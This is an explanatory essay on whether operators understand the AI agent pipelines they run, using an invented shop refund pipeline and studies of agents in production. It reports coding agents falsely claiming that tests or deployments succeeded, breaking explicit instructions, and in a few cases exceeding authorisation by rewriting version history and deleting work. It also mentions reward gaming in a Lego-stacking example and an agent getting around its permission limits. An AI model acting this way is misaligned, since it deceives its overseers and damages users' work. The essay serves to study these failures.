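# How well operators understand the AI agent pipelines they deploy

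## What an agent pipeline is and what it means to understand one

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. An AI agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action, such as searching the web or editing a file, and receives the result before choosing the next one. Companies connect agents and models to databases, payment systems and other software to form a chain called a pipeline, which does work that clerks or programmers used to do. A pipeline's operator is the person or team that runs it and is responsible for what it does.

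Most parts of an agent pipeline are ordinary, and a competent person could check the work of any one of them. That doesn't mean the operator understands the whole pipeline, which would require knowing what it contains, what it did, why it did it and what it will do next. How well operators know these things is an open question.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) follows a single request through the loop that drives Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A user asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. The program around the model adds this request to the end of the prompt, which already contains standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and a note on which folders the agent may write to. It then sends the prompt to the model. The model replies with either a message for the user, which ends the loop, or a request for a tool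 call, in this case a command that prints the README file. The model cannot run the command itself, so the program runs it, adds the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The next reply may request another tool call, and the program adds that output to the prompt too. One user request can go through this loop hundreds of times.

Codex sends the full history every time, so the prompt at each step is all the model has to go on, and any explanation of what the agent did has to start there. Each model has a context window, a limit on how much text it can handle in one call. Once a conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces the history with a shorter substitute, a step called compaction. The substitute includes an encrypted item that the user cannot read, so from then on the operator no longer has the full text the model works from.

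*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes much the same cycle for Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw, an open-source assistant. The differences between such products are therefore mostly outside this cycle, in the model and everything around it.

### The scaffold

The ordinary code and prompts around a model make up its scaffold, which many authors call a harness. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines the harness as the part of the system that determines what the model receives, which tools it may call, where the system keeps its state, when checks run and when execution may stop. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) divides it into eight components, including tools, memory (whatever the system carries over from one call or session to the next), standing instructions, permissions and the sandbox.

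They distinguish permissions from the sandbox because the two provide different protections. A sandbox limits which files and networks a process can reach. Permissions determine what the agent may do within those limits without asking a person. An agent in a sound sandbox can still delete every file in it if its permissions allow that. An operator who knows only that a product has a "security layer" doesn't know which of these protections it has. An operator could easily misjudge Codex's protections, for example, because its sandbox covers the built-in tool for running commands, but tools that the user connects from outside servers have to enforce their own limits.

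An operator who knows which model a pipeline uses knows only part of what determines its behaviour, because the scaffold also matters. Gertler and colleagues collect comparisons in which the model stays fixed and the scaffold changes. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% on a set of fifty mobile-app tasks in one scaffold and 12% in another, a difference of only about five tasks. A firmer result comes from 169 programming tasks under tight context limits, where one package of scaffold changes raised the number of complete solutions from 43 to 72.

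### A refund pipeline in five parts

Many pipelines use several models, each with its own prompt. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers, describes common arrangements, such as having one model sort incoming requests so that each kind is handled by different steps, or having one model draft an answer and another criticise it. The guide also separates workflows, in which code fixes the order of the steps, from agents, in which the model directs them. Most business systems mix fixed rules with some autonomy, according to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from IMDA, a Singapore government agency. The following example, an invented pipeline for an online shop, also mixes the two.

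A customer writes that a kettle, bought forty days ago, arrived with a cracked base, and asks for the money back.

| Part | What it receives | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Sorter (a model) | The customer's message | The label "damaged goods" and the order number |
| Document search | The label and the message | Passages from the shop's policy files |
| Drafter (a model, run as an agent) | The message, the order record and the passages | A proposed decision, with an amount and a reason |
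| Checker (a model) | The draft and the passages | Approval, or an objection that sends the draft back |
| Payment tool (ordinary code) | The order number and the approved amount | Money to the customer and a confirmation to the shop |

The sorter and the checker each make a single model call. The drafter runs in a loop, so if the passages don't settle the case, it can query the document search again before deciding. The scaffold surrounds all five parts and has settings that few employees look at. The drafter has an instruction to be generous to long-standing customers. The checker may send a draft back twice, after which the case goes to a person. The payment tool refuses any sum above £200.

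The £200 cap is enforced in code, so it holds whatever the models write. The line about generosity is text in a prompt, which a model usually follows but sometimes doesn't. IMDA advises organisations to build limits on riskier actions into the system itself rather than rely on prompts.

### Who builds, who runs and who watches

A pipeline involves at least four roles. The model developer trains the model. The builder connects it to tools and writes the scaffold. The operator runs the resulting system and is responsible for it. The overseer is assigned to watch the system's work and to correct or stop it. IMDA also includes other suppliers, such as firms that provide platforms and tools, and notes that one organisation may fill several roles at once.

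OpenAI comes close to filling all of these roles for ChatGPT Agent. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), the company controls the model and the scaffold and can observe the setting in which the agent works. The index contrasts this with Breeze, an agent builder from the business-software firm HubSpot. Breeze runs on OpenAI's models, HubSpot supplies the platform, and HubSpot's customers fill in the templates and deploy the agents. HubSpot cannot anticipate every use, its customers cannot inspect the model, and Staufer and colleagues judge that neither fully sees what the other contributes. They worked mainly from public documents, so their conclusion is about how the product divides control, not what any customer knows. Nearly all of the thirty agents they documented depend on the GPT, Claude or Gemini models.

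Suppose the shop rents its refund pipeline from a software firm, which rents the models from their developer. The shop is then only the operator, and someone on its customer desk is the overseer. The shop can edit the policy files, the software firm can rewrite the drafter's instructions, and the model developer can replace the model. Any of these changes could alter the decision on the kettle, and the other two parties might never learn about it. A large retailer that builds its own pipeline would be both builder and operator, though it would probably still depend on someone else's model.

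### Four tests of understanding

An operator can understand a pipeline in some ways but not others. Four tests of understanding are whether the operator can list what is in the pipeline, reconstruct what it did, explain why it did it, and predict what it will do after a change. Suppose the shop refunded the kettle although its policy gives customers only thirty days to report damage, and the operator wants to know what happened.

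Listing a pipeline's contents means answering questions such as which model version the checker runs on today and which files the document search covers. The product's documentation may not contain the answers. Gertler and colleagues distinguish between what ships in a release, the configuration in force when a run begins, and changes during the run. They propose that products record all three, and note that Claude Code, their worked example, does not produce the run-level records by itself. Bolin explains that outside servers connected to Codex can change the tools they offer in the middle of a conversation. Anthropic says that wrong assumptions about what lies "under the hood" of ready-made agent frameworks are a common source of customer error, but gives no figures.

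An operator with a full and current inventory may still be unable to reconstruct the kettle case, because she also has to know what each part received and returned for that order on that day. She needs a trace, which is the stored record of one run. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) lists four things that each step of a trace contains: the agent's reasoning, its response or proposed action, the action it took and what the environment returned. If the shop kept the final decisions but threw away the search results, she can trace the case back only as far as the drafter. Running the case again can't replace the missing record, because a model can give different answers to the same input.

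Now suppose the search results are on file and show that the drafter received two passages on damaged goods: the current thirty-day rule and an older sixty-day rule from a file that nobody had removed. She has reconstructed the run, but she still has to explain why the pipeline paid the refund. The old rule is the obvious possible cause, but the same prompt included the instruction about generosity, and this customer had shopped there for years. Explaining the refund means identifying which part, acting on which input or setting, made the difference. The drafter's stated reason is weak evidence, since IMDA warns that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully describe its actions. A better method is to run the case many times without the old rule, then many times without the instruction, and see which omission stops the refunds.

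Research on chains of models has a more formal way to find the stage at fault. Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, had one model plan an answer, a second work it out and a third review it, and traced each wrong result to the earliest stage whose mistake the later stages did not correct. The method needs questions with known answers, so a shop with a disputed refund would first have to decide what the right answer was.

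Suppose, finally, that the old rule was the cause and the operator deletes the file containing it. She predicts that tomorrow the pipeline will refuse claims after thirty days, and it does. But the deleted file also held the only rule on gifts, so the drafter now turns down every gift return. She did not predict this, although her explanation of the kettle was correct.

Prediction has a longer history as a measure of understanding. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) uses two established tasks. In forward simulation, a person estimates what an AI system will output for a given case. In counterfactual simulation, the person changes a feature of the case so that the output flips. An overseer at the shop could try both on the kettle message. Explanations don't necessarily help with either task, so *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tests whether they do in a two-phase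 experiment with human participants. The four tests also don't form a strict hierarchy. A clerk who has watched refunds for a year may predict quite well that complaints with a photograph succeed, without knowing why.

These simulation tasks vary the case but keep the system fixed, whereas operators face the harder problem of a system that changes. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) held one model fixed and ran 35 successive releases of the Qwen Code scaffold on fifty bug-fixing tasks. Later releases showed no statistically significant improvement in the share of tasks solved, but they processed nearly twice as much text and made nearly twice as many tool calls. Fifty tasks on a single product could miss a small gain, but the increase in usage is hard to dispute. Users of coding agents regularly complain that performance declines after updates,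 and they usually blame the model.

### No superhuman component

A competent person could check the work of every part of the refund pipeline, given time, so the pipeline has no superhuman component. Checking the work does not require understanding a model's internals. Nobody can read a model's billions of numerical weights and see why it labelled a message "damaged goods", but anyone can read the message and judge whether the label fits. A model can therefore be faster than any clerk, or have more policy text to hand, and still count as an ordinary part. A model would not count as ordinary if it refused refunds because of a pattern across millions of purchases that no investigator could confirm or refute.

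The condition that no part is too clever to check is useful because such a part could account for any amount of confusion among the people who run the pipeline. Without one, a failure to understand has to come from size, change, hidden settings or interaction. The opacity of the weights does not belong on this list. No operator can say what went on inside the drafter, but the test of explanation requires only identifying which part and which input made the difference, and an operator can find that out by experiment without examining the model's internals.

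The condition "given time" is hard to meet at scale. If a clerk needs two minutes to check each part's work, checking five parts takes ten minutes per refund. A shop with 2,000 refund requests a day would need about 42 clerks on eight-hour shifts to check everything, and would then have little reason to keep the pipeline.

A change can make an agent perform worse and still pass automated checks. Every concrete case of decline that Ben Sghaier and colleagues documented in Qwen Code passed all of the project's checks, which test whether the code works, not how well the agent performs with it. Users may also not see some settings, even when nothing changes. In Codex, the user writes only the last lines of the first prompt. The rest comes from files bundled with the product and from instructions that the program gathers from several places.

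Interaction is the hardest of the four to see by examining the parts separately. The shop's checker receives the draft and the policy passages but not the customer's message. If the sorter mislabels a complaint, the search returns the wrong passages. The drafter may then follow those passages faithfully, and the checker finds that the draft matches them. IMDA gives another refund example, in which a support agent offers refunds to settle complaints quickly and a revenue-protection agent blocks refunds above a threshold, each doing what its designers intended.

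Barrak measured a similar effect on 127 programming questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro alone answered 99% correctly. When Gemini was the planner, a Claude model the executor and GPT-4o the critic, in a plain chain where each passed its answer to the next, only 72% of the final answers were correct. The later models had presumably replaced correct answers with wrong ones. A structured handoff between the same models, in the same order, brought accuracy back to 99%.

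## The proposal to build AI from steps that people can check

Between 2019 and 2023, before many businesses ran agents, several researchers proposed building advanced AI from parts whose roles people understand, mainly for safety. They worried that a single large model trained to get results might get them by means that nobody could inspect. They thought people might still be able to check a system made of ordinary steps with visible connections, however capable it became. The refund pipeline looks much like what they described, so if they were right, its operator should be able to understand it.

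### Supervising the process

*Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022) argues for building AI from steps that people can check. Stuhlmüller and Byun wrote it for Ought, a research organisation that was developing an AI research assistant. They place machine learning systems on a spectrum. At one end, developers adjust the whole system until its final results score well. At the other, people split the task into steps they understand and judge each step by whether it is the right thing to do at that point.

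One of Ought's examples is a literature review on whether iron supplements would help a particular person. The system clarifies the question and searches for papers. It then checks whether each paper's participants resemble that person, whether the study is a randomised trial or a review of such trials, and whether the risk of bias is acceptable. It discards papers that fail and summarises the rest. A reader can dispute any of these judgments without knowing whether the final advice is right, which is useful because there may be no way to score it. Forecasts over several decades have the same problem because the outcomes arrive too late to train on. Ought also expects that a capable system trained on scores will eventually find ways of raising them that its designers never wanted.

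The proposal assumes that someone can split the job into short tasks that each make sense alone, and that a person can recognise a good step on sight. Ought concedes that it is hard to keep a system in this form. Developers can almost always improve a system on a single measure by training its parts together, and the parts' names then stop describing what they do. MuZero, a game-playing program, has separate networks for representing a position, predicting how it will change and evaluating it. Its designers trained all three together to win games, so the predicting network need not contain any model of the game that a person would recognise.

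One reader of the post doubted that companies would resist this pressure, but suggested that cost might keep systems modular anyway, because one general-purpose network can serve many products. Agent pipelines work roughly this way today. Most builders rent their models and cannot train them together.

They can still tune the prompts together. Suppose the shop adjusts every prompt in the refund pipeline until complaints fall. The sorter may start to label late deliveries "damaged goods", because that label leads to refunds and refunds stop complaints. The pipeline diagram would look the same, and an operator who relied on it would be wrong about what the sorter does.

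### Plans and memories in plain language

*Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2023) argues that agents built around a language model are unusually easy to interpret, because they store their goals, observations and plans as sentences. Its main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues filled with such agents. The program records what each resident observes, has the model score these memories for importance, and feeds the relevant ones back to the model, which writes a plan for the day. One resident, Sam Moore, wakes up with the goal of running in a local election and spends the day canvassing. The plan that explains his behaviour is stored in a file that anyone can open and read.

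Older agents learned from numerical rewards, which are easy to get wrong. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe an experiment in which researchers wanted an agent to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. The agent learned to flip the red brick over instead of stacking it. A designer could ask a language agent to put the red brick on the blue one.

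They accept that the model itself remains opaque, but argue that human brains are opaque too, and people still explain one another's behaviour by beliefs and plans. They put a lot of weight on this. An earlier estimate put the risk that humans lose control of a future general AI, with catastrophic results, at about 10%. They calculate that language agents would lower it to 1.9% on modest assumptions, or 0.05% on stronger ones. Both figures are illustrative rather than measured.

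A person who reads an agent's files also has to know how the scaffold uses them. Suppose the scaffold passes only the ten most recent notes to the drafter. An operator could read an older note that forbids refunds on sale items and wrongly conclude that the rule is in force.

Some products have since moved away from the design that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini had in mind. They doubt that the model could pursue hidden aims, partly because its prompt doesn't reveal that its outputs drive an agent. Codex's prompt, however, describes the available tools and folders on every call. They also expect that people could read anything a model stored in memory for later use, but Codex's compaction step leaves an encrypted item that the user cannot read. Even when a model's plans are readable, its stated reasoning is doubtful evidence of what produced its actions.

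### Containing the parts that nobody understands

*Cognitive Emulation* (2023), a statement of principles from the AI company Conjecture, proposes limiting how much of an AI system is opaque. It calls computation "Magic" when it works without anyone knowing how. Builders should use as little Magic as possible and mark where it is, as programmers in the language Rust write "unsafe" above code that lacks the usual memory protections. The rest of the system should reason as people do, and be "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". Its failures would then resemble human failures, which societies have long experience of containing.

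Conjecture relies on a careful user and admits that a negligent one could undo the benefits. It withheld most technical details because other companies were racing to build more powerful systems, and commenters complained that they could not tell whether the approach was feasible or competitive. A later page from Conjecture is a little more specific and recommends building AI by component and using language models sparingly. By that standard, the refund pipeline has a lot of Magic, since at least three of its five parts are language models.

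Drexler's proposal requires the least of the people checking the system. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes advanced AI as a collection of services, each with a limited task. Drexler expects the parts to stay opaque, and some may be superhuman, so his proposal does not depend on people being able to check each part's work. People would instead control what enters and leaves each part. A part cannot pass on information it never received, and a monitor can watch which services a system uses. A food-production system could use food delivery services without causing concern, but it should set off an alarm if it used services for synthesising neurotoxins.

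In a 2023 essay on what he calls open agencies, Drexler describes a system in which separate models propose plans, criticise them and carry them out. Each plan has to be clear enough for the next component to act on, and people may be able to read it too, "with caveats".

Restricting the information a step receives also limits the mistakes it can catch. The shop's checker never receives the customer's message, so it cannot leak it, but it also cannot catch the sorter's mistakes.

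### From the parts to the whole

The hope that a system of modest parts will be understandable can be written as a short argument:

1. A competent person can check each step.
2. The connections between steps are open, so a person can see what passes along them.
3. Therefore a competent person can check the whole.

The conclusion does not follow from these two premises alone. An operator who could check any step may not have time to check them all. Checking every step can also still miss a failure, because each check tests only whether the step did its job with the input it received. In the kettle case each step did, yet the shop paid a refund that its current policy ruled out.

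The argument works best for a single finished run. If the shop kept a full trace, an operator who checked it against the current policy would find the sixty-day rule in it. It is much harder for her to predict what the pipeline will do with thousands of future messages.

If a job takes *n* steps, each step is right with probability *p*, and errors are independent, then the chance that every step is right is *pⁿ*.

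| Steps | Each step right 99% of the time | Each step right 99.9% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 50 | 61% | 95% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |

For all fifty steps to go right in 99% of runs, each step can fail only about once in 5,000 attempts. The formula overstates how often agents fail if they notice and repair their own mistakes, since it treats every error as final. But a coding agent may go through its loop hundreds of times for one request, so even small error rates matter.

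Checkers are the best way to limit how errors accumulate over many steps. Suppose each step has a checker that catches and corrects nine errors in ten. The error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the chance of completing fifty steps with no uncorrected errors rises from 61% to 95%. A pipeline can therefore be reliable even if its steps and checkers are imperfect, as long as the checkers' mistakes are independent of the steps' mistakes.

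The steps' failures often aren't independent, because the steps share a model, a prompt or a source of data. This doesn't necessarily hurt a plain chain. If ten steps all fail on the same 1% of cases, the chain still gets 99% right, which is better than the 90% in the table. But a checker is less useful if it shares the drafter's weaknesses, because it fails in the cases where the shop needs it.

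Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest, in a note, that an agent could be set to act only when ten copies of its model all recommend the same plan. Suppose each copy recommends a certain bad plan one time in a hundred. If the copies err independently, all ten will recommend it once in a hundred billion billion cases. If they share the misunderstanding behind the plan, all ten will recommend it one time in a hundred, and the nine extra copies add no protection. Real copies would fall somewhere between these two cases. Random variation in their answers would expose an occasional slip, but probably not a misunderstanding that they all learned in training.

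Using models from different developers would help, but the other shared causes would remain. The shop's drafter and checker read the same policy passages, so the outdated rule leads both to the wrong answer. If someone also copied the instruction about generosity into the checker's prompt, the checker would start to approve refunds it should question.

The number of possible interactions also grows faster than the number of parts. A pipeline with *n* parts has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so five parts have 10 pairs, eight have 28 and twenty have 190. Eight parts also form 56 groups of three. Most pairs never exchange anything. For example, a plain chain of eight parts has only seven handoffs, and restrictions of the kind Drexler proposes can keep the number low. But parts can affect each other without exchanging messages, for example by editing the same file or drawing on the same budget.

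The handoffs between parts of a pipeline can matter more than the parts themselves. Barrak's three models scored far better with a structured handoff, and testing each model separately could not have shown that difference.

### The objection from research on complex systems

The sociologist Charles Perrow made a general case against reasoning from parts to wholes in *Normal Accidents* (1984), a book that grew out of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that when a system's parts interact in ways that operators do not expect or cannot see, and events follow one another too quickly for anyone to step in, small failures will sometimes combine into an accident despite everyone's precautions. In that sense, the accident is normal. At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open while a light in the control room suggested that it had closed. The light showed only that the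 signal to close had been sent. An engineer could have understood both the valve and the light and still not foreseen how they would mislead operators together.

Perrow's two properties also suggest remedies that don't require changing any model or prompt. The refund pipeline pays as soon as the checker approves. If the shop held each payment for a day, somebody would have time to catch a mistake.

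Cook (1998), in *How Complex Systems Fail*, reached similar conclusions from medicine. He argues that complex systems always contain flaws and keep running because backups and people make up for them. A disaster requires several small faults at once. Each looks harmless beforehand, so someone reviewing the parts is likely to dismiss the faults that matter. Cook concludes that safety is a property of the whole system, not of its components.

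He also rejects the search for a single root cause. The sixty-day rule would have done no damage if the checker had worked from a separate, current copy of the policy, so deleting the old file fixes only one of the conditions that led to the refund. Cook warns that remedies after an accident usually make a system more complex, and that every change can create new ways to fail. People are the part of the system that adapts, and an experienced clerk might have known the sixty-day rule was out of date and ignored it without telling anyone. The shop lost that protection when the pipeline took over the clerk's work.

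Cook's treatise is a few pages of numbered assertions with little data, and he had hospitals, transport and power generation in mind, where the stakes are high. Still, people who run software recognised their own work in it. *How Complex Systems Fail: A WebOps Perspective*, a 2009 blog post, recommended it as required reading for anyone in web operations.

SNAFUcatchers' *Winter storm STELLA* has more detailed evidence from a 2017 workshop, where about twenty people from Etsy, IBM, the stock exchange IEX and Ohio State University went through failures in the companies' own software. In one case, a team setting up a single test server changed an installation script to fetch the newest version of Apache, a program that serves web pages. An automatic update process picked up the changed script and began installing the new version on several hundred other servers, where it failed to start. Some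 of the monitoring tools also depended on Apache, so the engineers lost some of their monitoring during the failure. The site survived partly because a few servers had faulty update processes and kept running the old version.

In another case, simple commands on a server took minutes to finish. The company had installed a tool that recorded every command for later audits, and the tool was waiting for a downstream logging system that had jammed. The engineers considered that possibility only late in their search.

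From such cases SNAFUcatchers draw what they call Woods' theorem, after the researcher David Woods: as a system grows more complex, any one person's mental model of it rapidly becomes less accurate. Engineers never see running software directly. They see screens, and infer the rest from models that are incomplete and soon out of date. (The computer scientist Peter Naur had argued in the 1980s that a program's text cannot hold its makers' understanding of it.)

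The companies chose which failures to present, so the workshop cannot show how common such surprises are. But none of these systems had a superhuman component, and their own engineers were still wrong about how they behaved. This refutes the claim that understandable parts guarantee an understandable whole. The cases also give the proposal some support, because the engineers could explain the failures afterwards, though nobody had predicted them, and they could do so because the parts were ordinary.

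Machine learning adds a difficulty that *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley et al., 2015) calls the CACE principle, for "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A trained model mixes its inputs, so changing one may change the weight the model gives to all the others, and engineers cannot improve one piece in isolation. The paper also warns of undeclared consumers, which are other systems that use a model's output without the knowledge of the model's owners. If the shop's stock team counted faulty kettles from the sorter's labels, a harmless-looking change to the labels would make the count wrong.

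The CACE principle applies less strongly to a pipeline of rented models, because editing the sorter's prompt does not retrain the checker. It applies almost unchanged within a single prompt, because the model processes the policy passages, the order record and the standing instructions together. An edit meant for one kind of case can therefore change the answer in another.

### How the proposers answer

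Drexler conceded in 2019 that some combinations of stable components could behave in unexpected and troublesome ways. He argued that developers can learn which arrangements cause trouble and avoid them, and can test the components separately as well as the whole system. He thinks this is far easier than trying to confine a single agent that rewrites itself. Ought expects most real systems to mix process-based and outcome-based supervision. It would be content if most systems were largely process-based, with a little training on outcomes, by the time AI is powerful enough to transform the world. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini add that an older, better-understood model could grade each plan for danger and block those that fail.

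These answers make a convincing case against one large black box. The shop's operator can at least find the sixty-day passage, which she could not do if a single network handled complaints and issued refunds. But the answers don't show that she will find it before the shop has paid hundreds of refunds under the old rule.

She might do better to check results. A commenter on Ought's post argued that people can do only a limited amount of supervision and might do more good by specifying the desired outcome well than by improving a complex process. Refunds suit this approach because the right outcome is usually clear within minutes. A clerk who compared fifty finished refunds a day with the current policy would probably notice the sixty-day error within a week if it were common, without opening any traces. The same clerk could do little to check a thirty-year forecast this way, and process supervision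 was meant for that kind of task.

Drexler wrote a more recent essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, after the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. In it, he makes the bolder argument that a system can be trustworthy because of how its tasks and oversight are organised, even if some components are unreliable. Spacecraft reach the Moon, for example, even though no single person understands everything about the mission.

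This brings Drexler close to Cook, since both look for safety in how the parts are arranged. Drexler also gives up the claim that a competent person can check the whole, and relies on an organisation instead. A space agency has engineers who work full-time on how the parts fit together, and reviewers who question their work. Drexler wants AI critics and monitors to do some of this work, with enough diversity to catch one another's mistakes. The shop has a checker that reads the same passages as the drafter, and one operator who also has other work.

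## A study of agents in production and what their builders report

A company without a space agency's staff can still keep its pipeline small and have people check the work, and many builders report doing both. Between April and November 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams that had built agents for real users and collected 306 survey responses from people who build agents for *Measuring Agents in Production* (2026). They kept the 86 survey responses about systems in production or in a pilot. The interviewed teams' agents include one that prepares insurance requests for clinicians, one that helps engineers diagnose faults in running services, and several that write or convert code.

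Survey respondents could skip any question, so many of the percentages come from far fewer than 86 answers.

### Short runs, readable prompts and human checks

In 68% of the deployed systems, the agent takes at most ten steps before it needs user input, and in 47% it takes at most four (60 people answered). Short runs are easier to reconstruct. At two minutes a step, a person can read a ten-step run in twenty minutes, but a coding agent's 200-step run would take nearly seven hours.

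Pan and colleagues asked survey respondents how many steps can run "until user input is required". They describe the pause as human intervention, which suggests that somebody checks the work, but user input is a broader category. A customer who types a follow-up message to a support agent supplies user input without checking anything.

The interviews are better evidence of control. Sixteen of the 20 teams fix the order of tasks in advance. The insurance agent always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. It has freedom only within each task. Just one team lets its agent explore freely, and that agent works in a sandbox, where automated checks test its changes before they go live. Seventeen teams wrote their own scaffold instead of using a ready-made framework, partly because the basic loop is simple to write. Those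 teams should find it easier than a company that rents a finished product to list what their pipeline contains. In the survey, however, 61% used a framework.

Fourteen of the 20 teams (70%) use models as the developer supplies them, without further training. People also write most of the prompts. Of 53 survey respondents, 34% write them entirely by hand and another 45% write them with a model's help. Only 9% use software that adjusts prompts automatically. Prompt tuning has therefore probably left few of these systems with labels that no longer describe what the parts do, as it might with the shop's sorter, though tuning by hand can also have this effect.

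About half of the prompts are shorter than 500 tokens (the word fragments that models process), or less than a page. But 12% are longer than 10,000 tokens, and the interviews suggest that such prompts grow as teams add rules and exceptions. A team with a prompt that long may no longer know why each line is there.

Pan and colleagues also report that 74% of the systems depend primarily on human evaluation. The survey question doesn't quite support "primarily", because it let respondents select every method that gave them confidence in their system's output. Of the 31 who answered, 23 selected human checking and about half selected checking by another model. The insurance pipeline described in the interviews combines the two. A model scores each answer and sends the doubtful ones to experts, who also review a random sample of the high-scoring answers, which gives them a chance to catch mistakes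 the model misses.

Checks like these show whether an answer is right, which is often what matters most, but not what caused an error. A nurse can correct a draft insurance request without knowing whether the agent found the wrong policy or misread the right one.

### Several models, few tests and old models kept running

Other findings suggest that builders understand their pipelines less well. In the survey, 59% of deployed systems combine several models, but only 22 people answered that question. Even if they were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 39% to 77%. Half of the interviewed teams also combine models, for instance by sending simple subtasks to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive one. Each extra model adds a handoff and often a prompt that someone has to keep up to date.

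Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams have no formal benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with known right answers). Instead, they compare versions on live users, ask experts or watch for problems in production. Benchmarks take a lot of work to build, and some teams spent months collecting and labelling cases. The insurance team also gets feedback late, because a mistake may be noticed only after it causes a financial loss or delays a patient's approval.

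Without a benchmark, a builder who edits a prompt can't quickly see which old cases now get different results. If the operator of the refund pipeline had run a benchmark with even one gift return, she would have seen what she broke when she deleted the file with the sixty-day rule.

Some teams keep old models running because newer ones break their pipelines. Pan and colleagues found that scaffolds, prompts and evaluations come to depend on the behaviour of a particular model. In one case they cite, a team whose agents help with software development has to run older models alongside the newer ones.

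This is a failure of prediction. The team chooses when to switch models, knows which part will change and can read all its prompts. If it understood how the pipeline depended on the old model, it could work out what else to edit before switching. Instead it learns about these dependencies when something breaks. Suppose someone told the shop's drafter to be brief because the old model rambled, but didn't record the reason. A new model that is already brief might follow that instruction by leaving out the order number, which would make the payment tool fail.

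Keeping the old model is still a sensible choice, and a team may know exactly what it needs to fix but lack the time. A team can't always put off switching, though, because 17 of the 20 teams use closed models, which they can run only as long as the developer offers them.

Builders can also be surprised by what their agents can access. One team gave its agent the same access rights as the employee using it, but reported that the agent could still get around those limits when tools and documents had conflicting permissions.

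When 29 builders ranked five categories of challenge, 38% put technical performance first. Only one ranked transparency and governance first, the category that includes making decisions understandable to people. This could mean that teams have little trouble explaining their agents, or that they have seldom tried.

### Who answered

Pan and colleagues warn readers not to treat their results as "fixed prevalence estimates". They found interviewees through professional networks and agent-focused events, and advertised the survey at a Berkeley summit, a practitioners' meetup, in an online course and on social media. Most of the interviewed teams are in the Americas. Some companies could not take part because of their own policies, and companies whose agents had failed badly were presumably less willing to talk.

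The survey instructions probably made builders look better informed than they are. Builders who had worked on several systems had to choose one, and the instructions suggested either the system they knew best or the one closest to full production, so few would have chosen a pipeline they had inherited and barely understood.

The respondents were also people who build agents, rather than people who oversee them. The engineer who built the insurance agent can describe its fixed sequence of steps, but the nurse who approves its drafts may know nothing about it. The study did not test what the builders knew, either by having them reconstruct a run or by having them predict the effect of a change. Pan and colleagues say they are now working on direct audits of deployed systems.

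The data end in November 2025, and the ten-step finding will probably go out of date first. Coding agents already run for much longer, and 2026 research on them covers people who both run an agent and watch its work.

### How programmers find out that an agent has gone wrong

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 sessions in which programmers worked with agents such as Cursor and Claude Code. The sessions date from September 2024 to April 2026, and the programmers had chosen to make the logs public. The researchers used a model, GPT-5.4, to find places where the programmer corrected the agent or objected to its work. In a second pass, the same model removed episodes that the log didn't support, which left 16,118. Two experts checked a sample of 200 and judged 93% of them genuine.

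In 38% of the episodes, the agent broke an explicit instruction. In 27%, it misread what the programmer wanted, for example by building a page with infinite scroll when they asked for pagination and meant separate pages. An episode could fall into more than one category.

The 23% of cases in which the agent misreported its own work matter most for operators' understanding. Agents said that tests, uploads or deployments had succeeded, and the programmer's next message showed that they hadn't. An operator who relies on the agent's summary has a false account of what happened and may discover the error only by trying the result.

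The logs show how the problem ended in only 1,504 episodes. In 91% of these, the agent fixed the problem after the programmer objected. The programmer took over in 6%, and the agent corrected itself in 3%. The last figure probably understates how often agents catch their own mistakes, because Tang and colleagues counted an episode only if the programmer responded to it. That rule also excludes mistakes that nobody noticed, so the study can't measure how often programmers miss mistakes.

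Programmers who notice a problem may still not know its cause. Tang and colleagues could not determine the cause from the log in 27% of episodes, and the proportion was close to half for faulty code and for false reports. When two researchers independently labelled the causes of 100 episodes, they agreed on 65%. The programmers may have known more, since they could open files that the logs left out.

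Problems also tended to recur within a project. If one session had at least one episode, the next session had one 52% of the time, compared with 34% if the first session had none. Programmers may have fixed the symptom but not the cause, or some projects may be harder for agents.

In about 90% of the episodes, the only harm to the programmer was extra effort and lost trust. Eleven episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse, mostly when an agent went beyond what the programmer had authorised, for instance by rewriting a project's version history and deleting unsaved work. Tang and colleagues attribute the low rate of damage partly to programmers catching problems early, and they warn against taking the low rate as evidence that the agents are safe.

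Programmers who use an agent inside a code editor tend to work alongside it, while those who run one from the command line tend to hand over larger jobs. Command-line sessions had about 5 episodes per 100 programmer messages, compared with 13 in editors. That could mean the agents made fewer mistakes or people watched them less closely. When an episode caused damage, the damage spread further in command-line sessions. It affected the wider project in 31% of damaging episodes, compared with 13% in editors, and reached outside systems in 8%, compared with 2%. The two groups used different agents for different tasks, so the way of working may not explain these differences.

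Episodes became less frequent over the period, but a growing share of them involved broken instructions or false reports. The growth in false reports was not statistically significant within either group alone, so the shift towards command-line use may account for some of it. Tang and colleagues conclude that continuous review by the programmer is unlikely to keep working as agents run longer in the background. Someone who returns to an agent after several hours will probably start by reading the agent's own report of what it did.

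### What industry surveys ask

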